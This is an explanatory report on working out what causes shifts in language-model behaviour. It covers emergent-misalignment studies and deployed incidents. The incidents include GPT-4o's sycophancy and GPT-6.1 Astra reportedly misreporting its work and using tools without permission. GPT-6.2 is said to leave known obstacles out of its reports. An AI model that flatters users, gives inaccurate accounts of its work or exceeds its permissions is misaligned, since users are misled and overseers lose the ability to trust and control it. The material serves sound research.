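In some experiments, researchers know which training data caused a model's shifts because they changed nothing else. They can then study how that data changed the model internally. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general.

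Jan Betley and colleagues reported broad effects of narrow fine-tuning in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

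Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the rate of misaligned answers depends strongly on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, but only 6% of the time on 48 they had preregistered.

They also ran a control experiment with nearly the same text, except that the user's request presented the insecure code as material for a security course. Fine-tuning on this version caused little misalignment, so the apparent intent behind the code seems to matter. This contrast may not hold for every model. When Nadaf fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

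Even when insecure code is the only cause in the training log, two questions remain about what happens inside the model. The first is whether a single fine-tune changes several behaviours, such as recommending crimes and stating falsehoods, through one mechanism. The second is whether fine-tunes on different data, such as insecure code and bad medical advice, work through the same mechanism. The answers can differ, since every fine-tune might strengthen the same three features, each affecting a different behaviour, or each fine-tune might work through a single direction of its own. To find out whether a fall in refusals and a rise in flattery share a mechanism, a developer has to study several behaviours in one model, but most published evidence compares different fine-tunes.

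### Restoring one part of the old model

To test for a single mechanism, a researcher first needs a candidate, such as an attention head, a feature or an activation direction. An activation direction is a direction in the space of the model's internal values that is associated with some behaviour. A common way to find one is to subtract the average internal values over harmless answers from the average over harmful answers.

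The researcher then uses activation patching to restore the candidate to the value it has in the old model for the same text. Ablation is cruder, because it removes the candidate's contribution or sets it to zero. The result for each behaviour B is

share of the shift removed = (B_new − B_restored) / (B_new − B_old)

Suppose the company behind the invented update restores one direction and gets these results:

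| | Old model | New model | New model with the direction restored | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 92% | 80% | 89% | 75% |
| Flattery | 15% | 35% | 20% | 75% |

If a single mechanism caused all the shifts, the direction should account for a large share of the change in every behaviour, as it does in this table. If flattery had fallen only to 34%, the direction would account for just 5% of the change in flattery but still most of the change in refusals.

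Almost any disturbance can alter a model's behaviour, so the researcher repeats the procedure with random candidates of the same kind, such as an equal number of heads in the same layers. If restoring random heads also removed 60% of both shifts, the 75% would be only weak evidence that the candidate caused them. The candidate also has to be small, because restoring every layer would remove every shift completely without showing anything about mechanisms.

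Finally, the researcher puts the candidate's new value into the old model. If refusals fall and flattery rises, the candidate is enough to produce both shifts. This alone wouldn't show that the update worked that way, because an edit can produce the same shifts even if the update produced them differently.

### Why scaling the whole update isn't enough

One shortcut is to multiply the change in every parameter by the same number, α. An α of 0 gives the old model, 1 gives the new one, and 0.5 gives a model halfway between them. Suppose this gives the following results.

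| α | Refusals | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 25% |
| 1 | 80% | 35% |
| 1.5 | 74% | 45% |

The update might consist of two unrelated sets of parameter changes, one that lowers refusals by 12 points and one that raises flattery by 20, even though the two behaviours move together perfectly. Scaling the update by α scales both sets equally, so no value of α can separate them. If the behaviours had moved at different values of α, that wouldn't show they had separate causes either. One mechanism could raise flattery at α = 0.3 and affect refusals only at 0.8, because refusals take a larger update to change.

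The same difficulty affects comparisons between fine-tuned models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures shifts in eight misaligned behaviours and pairs each harmful dataset with a matched benign one. If a single principal component accounted for most of the variance in such shifts, the cause could be one mechanism behind all eight behaviours. It could also be several mechanisms, if the fine-tunes differed mainly in how strongly they changed the model. Separating these explanations requires intervening on one part of the change while leaving the rest in place.

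### Do different fine-tunes share a direction?

Anna Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 that different fine-tuned models represent misalignment in a similar way. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) recounts that they extracted a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned models and found that the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8.

Nadaf found similar agreement between three published fine-tunes, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. After he subtracted the part of the internal shifts that all the models shared for general reasons, the remaining shifts had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes to the same model.

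These three datasets have a similar format, in which users ask for advice and receive bad advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* tested data in other formats, using a Qwen model and an OLMo model with 32 billion parameters each. Directions from advice and general chat data were very similar. Directions from code data had little similarity to those directions in any layer, and sometimes the similarity was negative.

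The ablation results are harder to reconcile with a universal direction. Removing a medical model's own misalignment direction reduced its misalignment, but removing the same direction from an insecure-code model with the same base significantly increased that model's misalignment. So bad medical and financial advice may well act through the same direction, while insecure code, the original example of emergent misalignment, seems to act at least partly through another.

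### Several personas in one model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked at features instead of whole directions. Because they work at OpenAI, they could examine GPT-4o itself. They fine-tuned it on insecure code and on incorrect answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and measured misalignment on 44 prompts.

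They also trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning. They then strengthened each of these in the original model and weakened it in the fine-tuned ones, a technique called steering. Ten features had the strongest effect on misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

The most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas in pretraining, and that training on bad answers strengthens the personas likely to give them. Because a persona affects answers on every subject, the model's answers get worse in general.

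The more detailed results suggest more than one cause. Strengthening the toxic persona feature produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors. Strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Different datasets led to different mixtures of bad behaviour. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. None of these mixtures matched the effect of any single feature.

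The features aren't fully independent, since their directions are more similar to one another than those of random features. Wang and colleagues also say that their understanding of how features relate to behaviour is limited, and their comparison between a feature for sarcasm in fiction and absurd answers used only one training run per dataset. Still, this is the most direct evidence on what one fine-tune does to several behaviours, and it suggests several related mechanisms.

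Vetter and colleagues, who traced such features to stories about villains, found a similar range in four open models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering a single feature could make up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. One feature can therefore be enough to cause broad misalignment, but broad misalignment doesn't prove that only one feature changed.

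Retraining can also reduce broad misalignment while leaving some of the narrow behaviour in place. Wang and colleagues took the model they had trained on insecure code and trained it further on a small number of correct answers. About 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated the misalignment, and correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

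Such repairs need careful controls. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely an effect of answer length. After the researchers equalised the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

### Did fine-tuning erase earlier safety training?

A simpler possibility is that the model loses what its earlier safety training taught it, without a harmful persona taking over. Giordani (2025) argues for this in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*. Losing one safeguard that many behaviours share would explain why they all shift at once.

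Giordani compared three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for programming: the base model, the version trained to follow instructions safely, and that safe version after fine-tuning on insecure code. One test answer expressed a wish to kill people who were dangerous to the model. The safe version gave this answer a low probability, while the other two gave it similar, higher probabilities. Giordani concludes that the insecure-code version has gone back to behaving like the base model.

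He also compared the gradients for insecure code and for the educational version, which has the same answers but different requests. Gradients from different datasets were often perpendicular or opposed. However, he had first subtracted the mean from the gradients, which can create opposition. If the average gradients for two equally large datasets are (10, 1) and (10, −1), they point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their common mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exactly opposite. Nadaf's measurements on another Qwen model suggest that something like this may have happened. The first training step on either dataset pushed the model towards misaligned answers, and insecure code pushed only about 7% harder.

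Giordani doesn't treat the gradient analysis as definitive proof of a cause. A more direct test is to fine-tune a model that never had the safety training. Wang and colleagues did this with a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request. Before the fine-tuning, it gave bad answers in a few narrow areas, with a misalignment score of 7%, but wasn't broadly misaligned. After fine-tuning on incorrect advice, it was about as misaligned as the ordinary version was after the same fine-tuning. Losing the habit of refusing therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the helpful-only model had learned other good habits that fine-tuning could have undone.

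In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested question by question whether fine-tuned models had simply reverted to their pretrained state. If they had, the fine-tuned and pretrained models should do badly on the same questions. Across 1,414 general questions, the average correlation between their harmlessness scores was 0.30, so the pretrained model's scores accounted for only about 9% of the variation. The correlation was also 0.30 on 320 questions about harmful topics. The comparison isn't ideal, because a pretrained model doesn't follow instructions well, and the team didn't compare the fine-tuned models with an unrelated pretrained model.

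Besides strengthening harmful personas, narrow fine-tuning probably also weakens some desirable features. In the models that Vetter and colleagues studied, it weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant while strengthening harmful ones. A developer who reversed only one of these changes should expect to remove only part of the shift.

### Three attention heads in three models

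Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, ran much of the restoration test on individual attention heads. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme-sports recommendations. On 168 prompts outside these subjects, the three models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

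For each model, Haseeb and Tahir first calculated a misalignment direction from 50 prompts, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. They then copied the output of each of the 368 heads in the layers before layer 23, one at a time, from the fine-tuned model into the original. They ranked the heads by how far each one moved the internal values at layer 23 towards the misalignment direction.

Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were in the top five for all three models. If each top five were chosen at random, the chance of even one head shared by all three would be less than 1 in 1,000. But the models share a starting point, and some heads may have a large influence on layer 23 after any fine-tuning. Ranking the heads of a model trained on good advice would help rule this out.

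The researchers then restored each model's top five heads to their original outputs while the model wrote its answers. For comparison, they also restored ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored | Share removed by the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% | 41% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% | 75% |
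| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% | 73% |

The last column assumes that the original model gave no misaligned answers to these prompts. In every model, the chosen heads worked better than each of the ten random sets. Coherence didn't fall, so the models weren't just producing nonsense that the judge couldn't count as misaligned.

These figures come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. The medical result is the least certain. The chosen heads reduced misalignment by 10.6 percentage points more than random heads did, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 20.2. Each top five also includes two heads that weren't shared by all the models, so the table doesn't show the effect of the three shared heads alone.

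Haseeb and Tahir tested the shared heads by copying their outputs from one fine-tuned model into another. They measured how much more probable a fixed misaligned answer was than an aligned one under each model. On average, heads from a different fine-tune restored between 59% and 119% of the effect of the model's own heads. The heads therefore seem to have a similar function in each model, although the medical model generated all the fixed answers, which may have favoured it.

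This is reasonable evidence that three fine-tunes of one small model partly converge on the same components. It isn't evidence about where fine-tuning made the important changes, since a head's output can differ merely because its input does. Haseeb and Tahir also measured only an overall rate of misalignment, so their experiment can't show whether, for example, criminal advice and false claims depend on the same heads.

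### What remains after the intervention

Restoring the heads left 59% of the misaligned answers in the medical model and about a quarter in the other two. A second mechanism might have produced the remaining answers. Or other heads or the feed-forward parts might carry the same signal, in which case there is one mechanism and the researchers restored only part of it.

The kinds of answers that remain could help to distinguish these explanations. Suppose a model gives 50 answers that recommend crimes and 50 that state falsehoods, and restoring some heads halves the total. If 25 of each kind remain, the heads probably carried part of a signal common to both. If 2 that recommend crimes and 48 that state falsehoods remain, the falsehoods must depend largely on something else. Because the total falls by 50% in both cases, researchers should report the reduction for each behaviour separately.

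A rate can also make an intervention look more complete than it is, since an answer counts as misaligned at an alignment score of 29 but not at 30. On ten other prompts, fine-tuning had raised the three models' preference for misaligned answers by about 0.29 on Haseeb and Tahir's scale. Setting the top five heads to zero reduced that preference by 0.066 for the medical model (23% of the rise), 0.148 for the financial one (50%) and 0.110 for the sports one (38%). These shares are all smaller than the corresponding ones in the table, though the comparison is rough because the prompts and the intervention were different.

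The result can also depend on when the researcher intervenes. Nadaf had an unmodified Qwen model read the same answers twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in internal activations reflected the kind of person the model took the speaker to be. He called the main directions of this difference a persona subspace.

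Removing these persona directions from the model's internal values throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But when Nadaf removed them only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, just 36% of the misalignment disappeared. He can't say whether the rest arose in other ways or the later intervention was weaker. Either way, a developer who examined only the finished model could seriously underestimate how much the persona directions had mattered during training.

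The fall to zero may not be specific to broad misalignment. On questions about the subject of its training, the model's measured tendency to give the bad advice it had been trained on also fell from 0.902 to 0. An intervention that merely stopped the model from learning to give bad advice would have produced the same results. Nadaf points out that this measure and the main result use the same alignment scores, so the experiment can't separate the removal of broad misalignment from a failure to learn the narrow behaviour.

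Interventions during training don't always help either. Nadaf cites an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt pushed a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction as it trained, and misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the rise to training compensating for the push.

### Why some questions go wrong and others don't

Fine-tuned models don't become equally bad at everything. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, harmlessness scores ranged from 73 on some questions to 99 on others. A single mechanism could still produce this range if it responded more strongly to some prompts than to others.

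Zhang and colleagues found some support for that. They measured how fine-tuning changed the model's internal values for each test question and training prompt. When a test question's values resembled those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, they tended to shift in a similar way. In a middle layer, this resemblance accounted for 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared with 3% for random directions. In the last layer, it accounted for only 26%. These figures don't directly measure how harmful the answers were.

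Fine-tuning shifted the model's internal values in different directions for different prompts. Zhang and colleagues' predictions of the shifts for the test questions kept improving as they used more directions, up to 128. If every prompt had shifted in the same direction, the average shift for the training prompts would have been enough to predict the test shifts. Some of the extra directions may have no effect on behaviour, so 128 is not a count of mechanisms.

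The training data matter too. Zhang and colleagues found that the pattern of scores varied more between narrow datasets than it would if the original model alone determined which questions went wrong. Their results are consistent with one widely shared mechanism whose effect depends on the prompt, plus other mechanisms that depend on the dataset.

### When a comparison tool invents new features

A developer might list everything that changed inside the model and count the items, rather than look for a known behaviour. A crosscoder is meant to produce such a list. Like a sparse autoencoder, it describes internal values as a sum of features, but it does so for two models at once. Each feature has a separate direction for each model. If the direction for the old model has a length of zero, the feature appears to be new.

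Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the standard crosscoder often labels features as new when the old model already had them. Training penalizes the length of each direction to keep the crosscoder's descriptions short, and this penalty can cause two kinds of error.

The first is complete shrinkage. As a simplification, suppose a feature's true length is a and the crosscoder gives it the length d that minimises (a − d)² + λd, where λ is the strength of the penalty. Then d is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.3, a feature with a true length of 1 in the new model gets a length of 0.85. If the same feature had a true length of 0.1 in the old model, it gets zero there. The feature therefore looks new, even though fine-tuning only made an existing feature ten times stronger.

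The other error, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is the same whether the crosscoder uses one feature for both models or a separate copy for each. The crosscoder may therefore list an unchanged concept as one feature the old model lost and another the new model gained. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions. A developer who counted these features would wrongly record two changes.

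They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2, a small Google model. The standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat version, but most failed a check for these errors. A BatchTopK crosscoder drops the penalty and allows only a fixed number of active features on average, so a duplicate takes a place another feature could have used. Most of the features it labelled as new passed the check.

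Minder and colleagues also measured how much of the change the features explained. They added features to the base model's internal values and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. With every feature included, this closed 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions over whole answers, and 78% over the first few words. The crosscoder's features don't account for the rest. Even the improved version doesn't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an existing one that now responds to different text. A list of new features can therefore supply candidates for the restoration test, but its length is a poor estimate of the number of causes.

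### Why an ordinary update may look different

Nearly all the evidence for shared directions and heads comes from models fine-tuned on one narrow subject. Some of the same researchers later studied 33 such models, including six with emergent misalignment, and found them unusually easy to interpret (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*).

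The researchers fed the opening words of 10,000 random texts to each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in internal values. The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning data. Yet when the researchers added a multiple of this average difference to the fine-tuned model's internal values, the model wrote text that resembled the fine-tuning data. One model, fine-tuned to express a love of cats, was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist and offered a "cozy cat coffee".

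An AI agent given the results of this analysis and allowed to send the models five prompts identified the general subject or purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the analysis, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

The team's explanation is that a model can predict the examples in a narrow dataset better if it always represents the subject they share, such as finance or cats. To test this, they restored the original values along the average difference. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models, and predictions of random text improved in two. This suggests that the models had overfitted.

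Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. Adding unrelated text to the narrow data also weakened the traces, even with only one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning examples. In some cases, the models then learned the intended lesson less well.

This limits what a developer can infer from emergent misalignment. Every example in a narrow dataset pushes a model in much the same way, so a single strong direction is more likely and easier to find. The new preference data in the invented update might cover thousands of subjects and affect refusals and flattery through many small changes. If the company found no common direction, that would be only weak evidence that the shifts had distinct causes, because the preference data could still have produced both.

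## What happened when developers traced shifts in deployed systems?

Investigations of deployed systems usually begin with complaints from users, who tend to describe a decline in vague terms. Investigators then have to work out what changed, when and for whom, often while the company is still changing the product. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have published several accounts of such investigations since 2025.

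### An early case, seen from outside

In 2023, many people complained that GPT-4 had become worse. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by giving the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-4. One task was to solve 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that runs and checks programs automatically. The website accepted 52% of the March version's answers but only 10% of the June version's.

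The June version had often put formatting marks around its code, which display neatly in a chat window but aren't valid Python. When the researchers kept only the code, the June version solved 70% of the problems, so its programming hadn't got worse on this test. Its behaviour had still shifted, because the prompt had asked for only code. But the researchers could test only the finished models, so they couldn't tell which change at OpenAI had caused the shift.

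### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI reports that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced their negative emotions. One could count these as five separate shifts or as a single shift towards sycophancy.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Within days, it published a longer account listing several candidate changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

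Changes that look harmless individually could have this effect together. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 3 points below a plain one, while each of two new signals scores it 2 points above. Adding either new signal alone leaves the plain answer 1 point ahead, but adding both puts the flattering answer 1 point ahead, so training makes flattery more likely. This example illustrates OpenAI's explanation but doesn't reconstruct what happened, because OpenAI identifies only one new signal and gives no weights.

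OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no test of the update with one component removed. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings plausibly contributed, but this doesn't show how much. The evidence on memory is weaker, because OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The rollback is better evidence that the update as a whole caused the shifts. If a behaviour appears with a release and disappears when the company restores the old version, any unrelated cause would have had to come and go at the same times. But a rollback reverses every component of the update at once, so it can't show which one was responsible, or whether the same one caused both the flattery and the fuelling of anger.

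OpenAI changed the system prompt the night before it began the rollback, so if flattery fell the next day, either change could have caused the drop. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, and its account gives no rates of flattery for the original model, the update or the patched update. Complaints are a poor substitute for these rates because people may stop complaining once they read that the company has withdrawn the update.

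OpenAI had run a potentially better experiment before launch, an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. A/B tests compare two versions over the same period, so outside events affect both. But OpenAI judged these tests by measures such as thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences and patterns of use. If users like flattery, it will look like an improvement on them. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the users in the test seemed to like it.

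### Three faults that looked like one decline

In August 2025, Claude users began reporting worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three separate faults in the systems that run its models. The faults were not in the models' parameters, so comparing saved checkpoints on properly working servers would not have revealed them.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | What happened | Repair |
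|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Some requests went to servers configured for much longer texts, and the answers were worse | Fix introduced from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious errors | Rolled back on 2 September |
| Compiler | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The same prompt could work once and fail the next time | Rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

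The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change Anthropic made to load balancing, which distributes requests between servers, sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, two days later, the fault affected 16% of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

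Negative reports rose sharply on 29 August. An analyst looking for a sudden shift in those reports would have found the load-balancing change, but that change worsened a routing fault that was already 24 days old. Reversing the load-balancing change or fixing the routing fault would probably have ended most of the extra misrouting, but only fixing the fault would have removed the original problem.

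Separating the complaints by model and platform makes the causes easier to tell apart. Of the three faults, only corrupted output affected Opus 4.1, and only the compiler fault affected Haiku 3.5. Neither fault affected customers who used Anthropic's models through Amazon or Google. Those customers could serve as a control group, since they used the same models without the faulty software.

Sonnet 4's problems are harder to trace because it had two of the faults and possibly all three. Anthropic couldn't reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the relevant change as a precaution. Any improvement in Sonnet 4 would be weak evidence that the compiler had harmed it, because Anthropic was fixing the other faults during the same few weeks.

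The evidence for Opus 3 is also indirect. *Model output quality* (2025) said in a 12 September update that Anthropic had identified an effect on Opus 3. The post-mortem five days later said only that user reports were compatible with the compiler fault and that the fault could have affected the model.

### When a repair hides another fault

The compiler fault had been present before August, but an earlier workaround had hidden it. Anthropic's engineers added that workaround in December 2024, after finding that the system sometimes dropped the most probable next word when the temperature was zero. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could give different results for which word was most probable.

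On 26 August 2025, the engineers released code that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. But the workaround had been masking another error. A shortcut for finding the most probable words sometimes gave completely wrong results.

Rolling back the August code could restore good answers without removing the error. A rollback can therefore identify the change that exposed an older error. Anthropic eventually replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation.

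Because the workaround had fixed the problem in December, someone reviewing the history could easily have concluded that there was only one problem. The error was also hard to study directly because its behaviour changed with unrelated factors, including whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Something similar happened the following spring, when users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three separate causes:

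- A change on 4 March lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers.
- A bug introduced on 26 March repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour.
- An instruction added to the system prompt on 16 April limited the length of the model's messages.

Because Anthropic made and reversed these changes on different dates, the calendar contains some useful comparisons.

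| Period in 2026 | Lower effort | Deleted reasoning | Length limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–26 March | Yes | No | No |
| 26 March–7 April | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7–10 April | No | Yes | No |
| 10–16 April | No | No | No |
| 16–20 April | No | No | Yes |

The first four rows contain every combination of lower effort and deleted reasoning, as a factorial experiment would. With separate daily measures of forgetfulness and coding quality, Anthropic could have estimated the effect of each change. But users' tasks might have differed between the periods, and some people may have installed the updates late. For the deletion bug, it would be even better to compare sessions on the same day that had and hadn't been idle for over an hour.

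Anthropic found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its internal tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments also hindered the investigation. One changed how the product displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the deletion bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the bug.

The bug also appears to have been a cause of two very different complaints. Without its earlier reasoning, the model had no record of why it had made certain choices, and it repeated itself. Users also reported reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. Claude Code normally saves the text of a conversation so that the next request needs less processing, but after the reasoning was deleted, the conversation no longer matched the saved text. Anthropic believes this explains the second complaint.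 It didn't report in its account whether usage returned to normal after the fix on 10 April, which would have been a simple test of that explanation.

Anthropic tested the length limits more directly, by removing individual lines from the system prompt and measuring the effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Users of Opus 4.7 had received the new model and the instruction on the same day, but the new model can't explain the drop in Opus 4.6. The 3% figure may be imprecise, because Anthropic gives no error margin and the drop appeared in only one of a broad set of evaluations, after weeks of testing had found nothing. The company removed the instruction immediately, which was sensible because doing so had little downside.

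### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unusually thorough attempt to trace a habit to a training signal. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere.

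The personality's system prompt called for playful language, so it could have caused the concentration even if training had played no part. To check the training, OpenAI compared answers to the same task that did and didn't mention goblins or gremlins. The reward signal designed for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Since the tasks were the same, the result can't be due to goblins appearing mainly in tasks that received high rewards anyway. The answers with goblins may have scored higher because they were more playful in other ways, but the reward would still have encouraged the habit.

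Goblins also appeared in answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned them during training and found that the rate rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For instance, if mentions rose from 10 to 20 per thousand answers with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.1 to 0.2 without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit had probably spread from the Nerdy training to the model's other answers.

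However, another reward signal that favoured goblins everywhere would produce the same parallel rise. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would show whether goblins still become more common in ordinary answers, but OpenAI's account doesn't report such a run. The concentration of goblins in one personality, the reward's preference for them within the same tasks and the timing still make a strong case for the Nerdy reward, but its role in the spread is less certain than its effect on the Nerdy personality itself.

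Later events are at least consistent with OpenAI's explanation. The company withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. But mentions rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had that personality. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and the fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Answers from earlier models can enter the training data for later ones, so removing the original source may not stop the habit.

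OpenAI then told GPT-5.5 in its programming tool, Codex, not to talk about these creatures, and published a command that lets users remove the instruction. Because of the instruction, a low goblin rate in Codex wouldn't show that anyone had corrected the model's parameters. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of the data. This is a reasonable way to get rid of goblins, but if they disappear, it won't be clear which measure was necessary.

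The investigation connected several small habits. OpenAI found the same overuse of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. It had first looked into verbal habits because users found GPT-5.1 overfamiliar, but its account doesn't establish whether the Nerdy reward also caused the overfamiliarity.

### Did GPT-6.1 Astra's problems have one cause?

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the model was less honest than its predecessors about what it had and hadn't done, and it used external tools and services without asking permission. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to stop before finishing a task.

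Rewarding finished tasks too heavily in training could have taught the model both to ignore limits on what it was allowed to do and to hide problems when it reported its work. The dishonest reports could equally have come from a separate reward for reports that sounded successful. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company would investigate the root cause.

A search in November 2026 found no published cause for the problems. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) repeats the reasons for holding the model back but doesn't explain what caused them. The public sources found so far don't show whether the problems shared a cause.

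GPT-6.2 offers weak evidence about whether exceeding limits and leaving problems out of reports had separate causes in its predecessor, GPT-6.1. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, especially those in which they carried out tasks as agents, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. If the new models stay within their limits about as well as GPT-6 Astra did but report less completely, the two behaviours can vary separately. They could still have shared a cause in GPT-6.1, since OpenAI's planned further training to reward correct behaviour might have repaired one problem more successfully than the other.

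### What companies choose to publish

Outsiders depend on the developers for the list of candidate changes, and the list can be incomplete. OpenAI admits that it didn't announce the April 2025 update in advance, because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that it included too little about the changes in its release notes. Anthropic writes that it doesn't usually share as much technical detail as it did in its 2025 post-mortem. Privacy rules also limited when its own engineers could read the relevant conversations.

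Companies also choose which investigations to publish. They have less reason to publish one that ended without an answer, or one whose answer would expose a trade secret or a legal risk. The published cases may therefore make shifts look easier to trace than they usually are. These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often several shifts share a cause, because nobody outside the companies knows how many investigations went unpublished.
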